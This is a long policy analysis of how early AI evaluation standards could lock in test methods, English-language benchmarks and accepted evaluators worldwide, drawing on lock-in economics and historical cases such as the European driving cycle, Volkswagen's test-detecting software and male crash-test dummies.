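# How the first adopted AI evaluation standards could lock in methods, languages and evaluators worldwide

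## What an AI evaluation standard fixes and who is adopting the first ones

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The evaluator, a person or organisation, usually gives the system a set of questions or tasks, scores its answers and reports the result. An evaluation standard is a written rule or guide that a public or recognised body has adopted for running such tests. Most of the first standards date from 2025 and 2026, and several are still drafts.

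The first AI evaluation standards are being written before the science is settled. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge, because it remains very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Buyers and regulators need some rule before anyone has the ideal one, and the worry is that the early rule will stay in place.

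### One chatbot, from test to certificate

Suppose a company in Dublin builds a chatbot that tells patients whether they should see a doctor about a symptom. The chatbot runs on a large language model that the company rents from a US developer. The model is a program that learned to produce text from a vast amount of writing. A chain of clinics in Nairobi wants to offer the chatbot to its patients, some writing in English and some in Swahili, and asks for proof that it works.

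The company will probably base its test on an existing benchmark (a ready-made set of test items with a scoring rule), because many are free to use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* (2026), advises evaluators to survey public benchmarks first. Academics and companies both write benchmarks, and a company sometimes writes one with a government. In October 2026, for example, the private firm Scale published a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, through a partnership with the US government's AI testing centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). For the Dublin chatbot, suppose a university team has written 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions in English, decided the right answers and proposed a pass mark of 85%. The questions, their language, the scoring method and the pass mark make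 up the test format.

A developer can run an evaluation itself or hire an independent third party. The Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside evaluators have fewer conflicts of interest and may notice different things. But a developer that picks and pays its own tester keeps some influence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on outside assessors that companies select. Governments also run some tests. In 2026 NIST, the US measurement agency, began a programme that scores models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

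Say the company hires a laboratory in London. The laboratory must decide whether to test the rented model alone or the whole chatbot, including the company's instructions, medical documents and filters. The model could pass while the chatbot fails, or the reverse. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that much evaluation research has looked at models, though people use the applications that developers build on them.

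In older fields of testing, accreditation gives clients such as clinics a reason to trust a laboratory. An accreditation body inspects the laboratory's staff, methods and records, usually against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and formally recognises that it is competent to do a stated kind of test. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse that would provide accreditation and funding for AI evaluators.

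Finally, the chatbot scores 92%, a certification body issues a certificate, and the company sends it to Nairobi. The clinics rely on the certificate, and the health ministry, an insurer and the patients may too, though few of them will read the full test report. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AI safety institute at ISED, a Canadian government department, asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. A certificate contains much less information than that. This one correctly indicates that the chatbot answers English exam questions well, but nobody has checked what the chatbot tells a mother who writes in Swahili that her child has had a fever for three days.

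### Method, language and accepted evaluators

Three parts of this arrangement could become hard to change, and for different reasons.

The method covers whether the model picks from four answers or holds a conversation, whether a doctor or an automated grader (a program, often itself a language model) scores the output, and what counts as a pass. Results from a new method can't be compared directly with old ones. If the chatbot gets 92% on multiple choice this year and 61% on simulated conversations next year, no one can tell from the numbers whether it got worse. Comparability is also a main reason to have a standard, and users who leave a common method lose it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects agreement among institutes to make evaluations easier to compare (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

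A test's language is the language of its questions and of the answers its grader can score, whatever language the standard is written in. A standard that leaves the choice of language open may still produce English tests if the available benchmarks are in English. Machine-translating 1,000 medical questions into Swahili costs little, but checking the translations, the correct answers and the grader takes people who know both medicine and Swahili. The original questions may also barely cover malaria. The work is even harder for a low-resource language, one with little text available for training or testing AI models.

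The set of accepted evaluators determines whose results count. If the Kenyan ministry accepts reports only from accredited laboratories, and all of those are in Europe and North America, it will not accept a report from a Nairobi team of Swahili-speaking clinicians, even if they have found a serious fault.

Methods, languages and evaluators can become fixed separately. A regulator could replace the test questions every year but keep accepting the same four laboratories, or it could admit any competent laboratory and find that all of them run the same English benchmark.

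### How a standard gets its force

A formal standard has passed through the procedure of a recognised standards body. Most formal standards are voluntary. People follow a de facto standard because others do, though no law requires them to. A voluntary guide can become one if enough buyers write it into their contracts.

*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, explains how EU law can give a voluntary standard legal effect. The European Commission asks a European standards body to write the standard. The finished text is voluntary guidance with no special legal effect until the EU's Official Journal cites it. It then becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the company meets the matching legal duties unless they find evidence otherwise. A company may prove compliance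 another way, but it then carries the burden of proof.

Conformity assessment means checking that a product, process or body meets a standard. The London laboratory's test of the chatbot can be part of such an assessment. Accreditation is a similar check on the laboratory itself. Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one country accepts test results or accreditations from another. If Kenya and the United Kingdom had one for AI testing, the Dublin company would not need a second test in Nairobi, and Kenya would accept the original certificate despite any gaps in the test behind it.

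### The bodies that write the rules

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) bring together national standards bodies and write international AI standards through a joint committee.

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards bodies (the third is ETSI), drew up the quality-management standard that supports the EU's AI Act. According to the cover page of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), member bodies must follow common rules on giving a European standard national status. Some members are from countries outside the EU, such as Norway and Switzerland, so a standard that the Commission requested for EU law reaches slightly beyond the EU from the start. Outsiders have trouble following how the committees work. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints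 about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, writes mostly voluntary technical guidelines. A report for NIST describes the American approach to standards as led by the private sector. NIST houses the federal AI testing centre, which tests models for dangerous abilities and signs voluntary agreements with developers. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and, according to NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its mandate, in NIST's *Center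 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

The US center's resources are small for that aim. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

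The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became coordinator, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China, India and Brazil are not members, and Kenya is the only African member.

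National AI institutes, such as those of the United Kingdom, Singapore, Canada and France, research how to test AI and supply much of the expertise behind the Network's advice.

### Adopted and draft instruments by December 2026

- July 2024, law. The EU published its AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The EU amended it in 2026, and it takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).
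- July 2025, voluntary guidance. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose models one way to show that they meet their duties under the Act.
- Early 2026, draft. NIST released NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and took comments until 31 March.
- July 2026, voluntary guidance. The Network completed its first best-practice document, on automated evaluation. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presents it as help for those who assess models for governments and businesses.
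- 3 August 2026, voluntary guidance. The White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It did not then disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.
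- August 2026, draft. NIST put out NIST AI 200-2, a method by which organisations build their own assessments, with comments open until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).
- 14 October 2026, voluntary standard with legal effect. EN 18286:2026, which CEN and CENELEC had adopted on 12 July, began to apply as a harmonised standard under the AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.
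- 24 November 2026, draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments, until 22 February 2027, on how to measure the extra ability that AI gives a person for a task.

No document on this list both carries legal force and explains in detail how to test a model. EN 18286 covers how a company manages quality rather than how to test, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The documents that cover testing are voluntary or unfinished. None of them obliges the Dublin company to use a particular set of questions, and NIST AI 200-2 advises organisations against one-size-fits-all tests. If a test format is becoming fixed in 2026, it is because of habit and convenience more than law.

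### The question in four links

The evaluation standards that a few bodies are now adopting could come to shape AI testing across much of the world, stay in use after better tests exist, and hide failures that matter in other languages and places. A standard is locked in when users keep it because switching would take too much money or effort, even if a better one exists. This can happen worldwide only if the standard is adopted early, spreads beyond its first adopters, and is hard to revise. Lock-in causes harm only if the test also misses something that matters elsewhere.

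The evidence for early adoption is in the texts and dates of the standards and laws. In February 2026 UK AISI wrote that there was not yet a settled scientific best practice for evaluating whole AI systems. Five months later the Network issued guidance on the narrower task of testing models automatically. Evaluators therefore first got written advice on the part that was easiest to agree about, which may not be the part that matters most to, for example, a patient in Nairobi.

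Evidence on spread comes from studies of whether other countries and firms adopt a large market's rules, and from observing which tests evaluators actually use. The best-known mechanism is the Brussels effect, in which firms apply EU rules everywhere they sell. The Network's own work shows a small case of spread. NIST (2026) said in February that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of the US centre's efforts, including its draft on benchmark evaluations, and the July guidance repeatedly refers readers to that draft. But the ten members wrote the guidance together, so uptake by a country that had no part in writing it would be much stronger evidence.

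Resistance to revision is the hardest link to judge from current events, because most of these documents are less than two years old. Economic theory can help identify the conditions under which users get stuck with a standard, and historical cases can show how often they did. A standard's long life alone is weak evidence that users were stuck with it, because it may have lasted by remaining the best available. Cases in which users replaced an early standard matter as much as cases in which they could not.

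The most direct evidence about failures that tests miss comes from experiments that keep the model the same and vary the language or form of the test. These experiments can reveal a gap, but not whether it could be closed. There are also historical examples of the consequences of such gaps.

All four links have to hold, so the chance of harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(adoption) × P(spread, given adoption) × P(resistance, given both) × P(missed failure, given all three)

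If every term is given an illustrative value of 70%, the result is about 24%, so someone can find each step likely and still think the whole chain unlikely. The terms also affect one another. Each additional country that accepts a test makes it harder to replace, so evidence that a test has spread widely should also raise the estimate of resistance.

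## Economic and political theories of why first standards persist

Most economic accounts of lock-in start from increasing returns, meaning that something becomes more valuable to the next user as more people use it. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. The drivers don't care which side they use, as long as everyone uses the same one. At first they drive on both sides, but then more of them end up on one side by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and everyone else joins them. Nobody could have predicted the winning side from the drivers' preferences, and it need not be the better one.

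### Arthur's model with two test formats

Arthur turned this story into a small mathematical model, best known from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), that also works for test formats. Suppose two ways of testing medical chatbots appear in the same year. Format A is multiple choice and format B uses simulated conversations. Evaluators arrive one at a time in random order, see what earlier evaluators chose, and pick one format for good. Half are laboratories, which prefer A because it is quick to score, and half are hospitals, which prefer B because it resembles their work. Each earlier adopter adds 1 to a format's value, because there are more results to compare with and more people who know how to run the test.

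| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 + A's past adopters | 8 + B's past adopters |
| Hospital | 8 + A's past adopters | 10 + B's past adopters |

With no past adopters, a laboratory picks A and a hospital picks B. A hospital changes its choice when

8 + A's past adopters > 10 + B's past adopters

which means when A leads by more than 2. Once A is 3 ahead, the next evaluator picks A whoever it is. The lead grows to 4, and A becomes still more attractive to the evaluator after that. B can never catch up. The same happens in reverse if B gets 3 ahead.

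Until then, A's lead goes up by one when a laboratory arrives and down by one when a hospital does, like a running count of coin tosses. At a lead of exactly 2, a hospital gets equal value from both formats and is assumed to choose B, and a laboratory is assumed to choose A when B leads by 2. Each format wins half the time, after an average of nine adopters. In a quarter of cases, the first three evaluators are all of the same kind and decide the outcome. If one evaluator has already adopted A at the start, A's chance of winning rises to two thirds, and with two it rises to five sixths.

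Reversing the result gets more expensive with every adoption. When A leads by 10, a government that wants hospitals to use B must pay each one more than 8, and each laboratory more than 12. A subsidy of 5 would change neither group's choice. Arthur warned that small subsidies don't revive the losing option and large ones can drive out the winner.

Neither format is better overall in this example, so the lock-in does little damage. Arthur also gave an example where lock-in is harmful. The first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster with use and would overtake A after 30 adoptions. Each adopter compares the current values and picks A, so B never gets the users who would have improved it.

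How fast a market locks in depends on how strongly adopters prefer their own format, compared with how much each earlier adopter adds to a format's value. If each earlier adopter added 0.1 instead of 1, a format would need a lead of more than 20, and lock-in would take 441 adopters on average. There are only about 200 countries, so if the adopters were national regulators, both formats would usually still be in use after every country had chosen. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from extra users level off. The gains may well level off in AI testing, since comparing a chatbot with 500 others is not much more useful than comparing it with 50.

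In Arthur's model, adopters also choose once and use only one technology, as drivers use only one side of the road. An evaluator can run the same chatbot through both formats. This is probably the most important difference between AI tests and the technologies that economists had in mind, though it matters less where a law or contract recognises only one of the results.

### Network effects and excess inertia

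*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several reasons why a product gains value as more people buy it. A telephone is useful only if other people have one. A popular computer attracts more software. A common car is easier to repair because more mechanics know it. An AI test can also gain value as more people use it, because there are more results to compare with, more software and translated questions, and more staff who can run it.

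In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers choose before they know how many others will join, so they act on what they expect. If they expect one firm to dominate, they pay more for its product, and it does dominate. The same costs and tastes can therefore lead to one supplier or to several. A test could similarly become a de facto standard because developers expect a regulator to require it, even if the regulator has not decided.

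They also found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose making their products compatible with others', even when compatibility would benefit society as a whole. Firms with small networks tend to favour compatibility. For AI tests, compatibility would mean a reliable way to convert scores from one format to another. A company that sells the leading test has little reason to help build one.

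Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked when users would stay with an old standard even though they would be better off moving to a new one together. They called this excess inertia. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) they showed that it need not happen if all users prefer the new standard and know that the others do. The trouble comes from uncertainty. Suppose that two laboratories use an old test, which is worth 5 to each. A new test is worth 7 to a laboratory if the other one switches too, and 2 if it doesn't. If p is the chance that the other will follow, going first pays only when

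7p + 2(1 − p) > 5

so p must be above 60%. If each laboratory puts it at 50%, both keep the old test, though either would gladly have followed the other.

The two laboratories could solve this problem by talking, and the Network gives its ten members a place to do so. But Farrell and Saloner found that talking can make inertia worse when users disagree about whether to switch. In later work they described the opposite danger, excess momentum, in which users rush to a new standard and strand those who can't afford to follow, such as a health ministry that has just trained its staff on the old test.

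### QWERTY and its critics

The standard historical example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, described how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter because the metal arms that strike the paper kept jamming. Remington, an arms maker, took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there were little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival layouts were appearing. One had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Then touch typing arrived, and its teachers used QWERTY from the start. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better machines were removing the original reason for it.

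David named three conditions behind this. A typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its layout. Each layout became cheaper to use as more people learned it. Manufacturers could move the keys more easily than typists could unlearn a layout, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. David cited US Navy experiments with August Dvorak's later layout as evidence that QWERTY was the wrong choice. The gain in speed in those experiments repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

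Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. They also tracked down the Navy report that was the best-known evidence for lock-in to a bad standard, and described it in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 who retrained on QWERTY gained 28%. But the report compared first and last scores for the Dvorak group, and averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the early tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who held the patent on his layout, reportedly ran the experiment himself, which would make it a developer's evaluation of his own product.

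QWERTY's early success may not have been an accident. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), the economist Neil Kay counted how often letters on neighbouring typebars, which were prone to jam, come together in *A Tale of Two Cities*. On an 1896 Remington, this would happen about once in 860 words with QWERTY, once in 27 with Dvorak's layout and once in 14 with an alphabetical one. Kay argues that the designers of the Italian, French and German keyboards moved a few letters to get the same benefit in those languages. His count is good evidence that QWERTY suited the early machines, but it has no bearing on David's complaint that people kept QWERTY after typebars stopped jamming.

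Part of the dispute is about what counts as an error. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), separated three degrees of path dependence:

- First degree: an early choice lasts, and nobody loses by it. Two medical tests are equally good, and everyone uses the one that came out first.
- Second degree: the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known. A regulator picks multiple choice in 2026 on the best evidence available, and in 2029 researchers find that conversations reveal twice as many dangerous answers.
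- Third degree: people know of a better option that is feasible and worth its cost, and they still don't take it. After the 2029 finding, every laboratory would gain from a joint switch, even after paying for it, but each waits for the others.

Only third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it requires unlikely conditions, because someone who knows that a better technology exists can usually profit from it. The technology's owner can subsidise the first users and recover the money from later ones, much as a landowner might offer cheap leases to the first firms in a new district.

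That remedy works less well for AI tests, because many have no owner who could earn the money back. A university that gives away a Swahili medical test has no later sales to pay for subsidies. Liebowitz and Margolis were also writing mainly about markets, whereas evaluation standards come largely from public bodies and committees. In *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims of lock-in to inferior options in private markets, but added that less is known outside them.

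Their definition also adds up costs and benefits across everyone, so a standard can be efficient by that measure and still hide serious failures in one place. If switching would cost a thousand laboratories more than it would save the patients of a few clinics, keeping the old test is not an error in their sense, even though patients in Nairobi could get dangerous advice that the test never covered.

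### Who gets to choose the standard

In Arthur's model, chance decides which standard wins, but political scientists have looked for the people who decide. Suppose two countries would get payoffs of 10 and 6 if both adopt test A, 6 and 10 if both adopt test B, and 3 each if they adopt different tests. Both want a common standard, but the first prefers A and the second prefers B. Once they have agreed on A, no change can help one country without hurting the other. Economists call the set of such outcomes the Pareto frontier.

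In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner studied disputes over the radio spectrum and international telecommunications. All the countries needed some arrangement, but there were many that could not be changed to benefit one country without making another worse off. The countries' relative bargaining power mainly determined which one they adopted.

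Krasner's cases do not support simple lock-in, however, because he found that earlier institutional choices had not constrained states much. The arrangements changed when new technologies gave states new interests and more bargaining power. If AI standards work the same way, a test that suits the strongest states could disappear quickly once it stops suiting them, but a weaker state would find it much harder to get a test changed.

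Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe, in *Setting International Standards* (2003), put more weight on organisation. Bodies such as ISO and the IEC work through national members, so firms benefit from a national system that passes on information early and presents a single position. Mattli and Büthe argued that European firms fit this arrangement better than American ones, whose system is split among many private standards bodies. Those who join late receive a nearly finished text, shaped by earlier participants, and pay to adapt to it.

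A European standard can begin with a block of countries, the members of CEN and CENELEC. In Arthur's model, a block of three would have decided the race between formats A and B from the start. A large market can also spread its rules without any committee, under conditions that the legal scholar Anu Bradford has described.

If organised participants choose the standard, its gaps should fall mostly on people who were absent, whereas gaps left by chance could fall anywhere. This can be checked. Kenya has a seat in the Network but also needs staff who can draft text and run trials, and Nigeria and Bangladesh have no seat. However, Japan, South Korea, France and Singapore, which has four official languages, are also members and have their own reasons to want tests in more than English.

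### Switching costs in AI testing

The most obvious drawback of changing an AI test is that new scores can no longer be compared directly with old ones. A regulator could run both formats side by side for a year to work out how their scores relate, but could not give the new test to models that developers have already withdrawn. Old scores also become less useful as models improve. If every chatbot scores 99%, the scores no longer help anyone choose between them, so less is lost by switching. Evaluators may still write harder questions in the same format and language, so the method can remain locked in even if the questions change quickly.

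Evaluators who use a common format can share the programs that run the test, the automated graders and the translated questions, an indirect network effect of the kind Katz and Shapiro described. AI should weaken this advantage, since a language model can rewrite 1,000 questions for another program or translate them at little cost. In Arthur's terms, each earlier adopter then adds less to a format's value, so a format needs a bigger lead to win. But cheap translation could also help the first English test spread. A ministry that can get a Swahili version in an hour may never pay for a test written by Kenyan doctors, which would have more questions about malaria.

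Staff trained in one evaluation method are the counterpart of David's typists. Mabrok (2026) points out in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that scientists spend years mastering one set of methods and then review each other's work by its standards. Similarly, someone who has spent three years learning to write and score multiple-choice tests has a reason to prefer them, and may be the person a regulator asks about the alternative. This obstacle to switching is probably still small, because the field is young and few people have such training. The American typewriter market was at a similar stage around 1880. AI agents that run tests themselves would also reduce how much staff must learn.

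Citation in law can also hold a standard in place, even if users gain nothing from others choosing it. A company that leaves a harmonised standard for a better test loses the presumption of conformity. Before a new version can replace the cited one, a committee has to revise the text, the members have to approve it and the Commission has to cite it. Lawmakers can weaken this effect by citing a general requirement instead of a particular test, or by setting a date for review. They can also use the law to break a lock-in by making everyone switch at once, as Sweden did when it moved all its drivers from the left side of the road to the right one morning in 1967.

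Accreditation can tie a laboratory to a method. If an authority has recognised a laboratory only for format A, the laboratory needs a new assessment before clients will accept its results on format B. It may also have bought equipment, written procedures and signed contracts around A. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared an organisation's codes and channels for handling information to durable capital, such as a building that is expensive to replace. Accredited laboratories also have a commercial reason to defend a rule that keeps newcomers out. An authority could reduce the problem by accrediting laboratories for a broad type of testing and letting them adopt new methods of that type without a fresh assessment.

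None of these arguments gives the size of the effect. In the same model, a market can settle after nine adopters or remain open after 200, depending on a number that nobody has measured for AI tests. David wrote that his keyboard story did not establish how much of the world works that way. If every regulator uses format A in 2035, determining whether the regulators are locked in will require finding out whether they knew of a better test, what switching would have cost, and who would have gained from it.

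## Historical cases of test methods that spread and missed failures

Regulators of cars and medical devices have had decades to find out what their tests missed. The European driving cycle test made cars look more fuel-efficient than they were. Testing seats and belts on a dummy shaped like an average man taught engineers too little about how women get hurt. The usual accuracy test for pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through a fingertip, passed devices that misread patients with dark skin. All three methods spread far from where they began, and two of the faults still haven't been fully corrected.

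### The European driving cycle

The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) was a laboratory test in which a technician drove a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. The car first stood for at least six hours at 20–30°C, according to TransportPolicy.net's *EU: Light-duty: New European Driving Cycle*. The technician then drove a slow urban segment four times and a faster segment once. The urban segment dates from 1970, and the faster one, with a top speed of 120 km/h, from around 1990. In 2000 regulators removed 40 seconds of idling at the start so that the test measured emissions from the moment the engine started.

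The test was originally meant to check exhaust pollutants, but the same run also produced the official figures for fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2). Buyers compared cars by those figures, many governments taxed cars by them, and from 2009 EU law used them to set CO2 targets for manufacturers. By then, a new test would have changed what every tax band and target meant.

Countries that copied European limits usually needed the European test as well, because a car's emissions in grams per kilometre depend on how it is driven. China followed European legislation closely and used the European test, the NEDC, until its "China 6" standard, according to Automotive IQ's *Real world emission testing*. Australian buyers also relied on NEDC figures, and Carsales' *Test v real-world fuel consumption gap widens* put their unexpected fuel costs at $600 or more a year.

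Most of what is known about the fault comes from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that published its first comparison of official and real fuel use in 2013. The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) drew on company fuel-card records, road tests by car magazines and other sources, and expressed the gap as a percentage of the official figure. The 2017 edition put the gap at 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2016, according to Wheels Within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures*. A car with an official figure of 5 litres per 100 km would have used about 5.5 litres on the road in 2001 and 7.1 litres in 2016. After 2012, the CO2 emissions of new cars fell by nearly 11% in the laboratory but only 2% on the road.

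Most of the growth in the gap must have come from the cars or from how manufacturers prepared them for the test. The gentle driving script could explain a steady gap, since real drivers accelerate harder and turn on the air conditioning, but the script hardly changed in those years, and drivers are unlikely to have become so much more wasteful. The rules let manufacturers choose favourable conditions, such as testing a light version of the car without optional equipment, and CO2 taxes and targets gave them a reason to use every allowance.

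The ICCT (2017) compared more than 1.5 million cars in the EU, the United States, China and Japan and found that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption had widened in all four markets. It grew fastest in the EU between 2001 and 2014. The United States and Japan used their own driving cycles, so the NEDC alone can't explain the widening. Uwe Tietge of the ICCT credited the smaller American increase to independent tests of cars already on the road, according to CleanTechnica's *Europe's Real-World/Official Vehicle Fuel Consumption Gap At All-Time High* (2017). That is plausible, though the four markets also differ in taxes, fuel prices and the kinds of cars people buy.

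Some manufacturers went further than using the allowances. In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed defeat devices in its diesel cars, software that detected the laboratory test and turned the exhaust controls fully on only during the test. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. It concealed emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and worked on both the American and European driving cycles. Researchers commissioned by the ICCT found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. A more realistic driving cycle would not have caught the cheating if the cars could still recognise the test.

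The replacement was the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). Its designers built the new cycle from recordings of real trips in the United States, Europe, Japan, China, India and South Korea, according to HORIBA's *Development and Status of the Worldwide Harmonized Light Duty Vehicle Test Procedure* (2012). European officials also wanted the test to be realistic for European driving, and the designers added a phase with speeds above 130 km/h. That phase is more relevant to a German motorway than to traffic in Delhi, so even a test based on data from six regions showed the influence of Europe, its most powerful adopter.

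New car types in the EU had to pass the WLTP from September 2017, and all new cars from September 2018. The ICCT expected the test to halve the gap between official and on-road CO2 emissions, but warned that manufacturers would find new loopholes. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more CO2 on the road than in the WLTP, so the ICCT's prediction about the gap was roughly right. Its warning about loopholes is now easier to check, because new European cars carry meters that record their fuel use. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (ICCT, 2026) draws on readings from about 8 million cars.

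Some countries that had borrowed the NEDC kept using it after Europe dropped it. China moved to the WLTP and adopted Europe's additional on-road test, which it modified for Chinese driving conditions. Chile and India still used the NEDC for their CO2 standards in 2024, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Methods of converting the type-approval CO2 emission values of light vehicles*. Switching cycles made results harder to compare, but statisticians could reduce this problem with conversion formulas, which the same document provides.

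### Crash-test dummies

Engineers built the first crash-test dummy in 1949 to make aeroplanes safer for pilots, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Vehicle Crash Tests*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, added a dummy to its rules in the 1970s. NHTSA's 2026 report to Congress, *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research*, describes how early designers started with a midsize man, then scaled the design down for a small woman and up for a large man. The Hybrid III dummy, which NHTSA still uses in its star ratings, dates from 1978 and represents a man who is 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighs 171 pounds, according to The Autopian's *Bipartisan Support for Female Crash Test Dummies Grows*.

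The male crash-test dummy spread partly through mutual recognition. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the same UN vehicle regulation accept each other's approvals, so the choice of dummy in one regulation affects car design in dozens of countries.

Ellway, Sandner and colleagues (2026) write in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that manufacturers design seat belts and airbags mainly for the midsize man because legislation requires nothing else. This is slightly too strong, since UN Regulation 137 also puts a small female dummy in the front passenger seat, and US rules have used one for years. But neither requires a dummy of an average woman.

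The best-known estimate of the harm comes from Bose and colleagues (2011), who studied US crashes between 1998 and 2008. They found that a belted woman driver had 47% higher odds of severe injury than a belted man in a comparable crash (95% confidence interval 28% to 70%). If 20 in every 1,000 such men were severely injured, about 29 in every 1,000 women would be. Jason Forman and colleagues at the University of Virginia later looked only at frontal crashes and found that women had 73% higher odds, after adjusting for the force of the crash, the occupant's age and build, and the car's model year.

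Other differences between men's and women's crashes could explain some of this. *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Matthew Brumbelow, who found that women more often drive the lighter of two colliding cars and more often drive the car that gets hit. When Brumbelow and Jessica Jermakian adjusted for such differences in 2021, women in frontal crashes still had 2.2 times men's odds of a moderate or worse injury, but almost the same odds of a serious or worse injury. In side crashes there was no significant difference.

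Craig and colleagues, who work for NHTSA, then ran the largest of these analyses, on US crash investigations from 2000 to 2022. They adjusted for up to 23 features of the occupant, the car and the crash. In the table below, 1 means equal odds for women and men, a higher number means higher odds for women, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Injury | All non-rollover crashes | Frontal crashes | Rear crashes |
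|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse | 1.39* | 1.46* | 1.26 |
| Serious or worse | 1.15 | 1.16 | 0.91 |
| Severe or worse | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Fatal | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Across 150 models covering different combinations of injury and crash type, women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 and men in none. Chance alone would produce about four significant results against women. This is only a rough guide because the models overlap, but 39 to none is hard to dismiss. The differences were most consistent for arm and leg injuries. The main weakness is that about 68% of occupants had at least one missing value, which the researchers had to fill in statistically.

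The gap in death risk between women and men has narrowed. According to NHTSA's report to Congress, women in the front seats had an 18.3% higher risk of death than men in similar crashes for model years 1960 to 2009, and a 6.3% higher risk for model years 2010 to 2020. Newer cars have better belts and airbags, and US frontal tests have included a small female dummy since the early 2000s, after NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) added it to the rules. Crash records can't separate the effect of the dummy from the effect of better belts and airbags.

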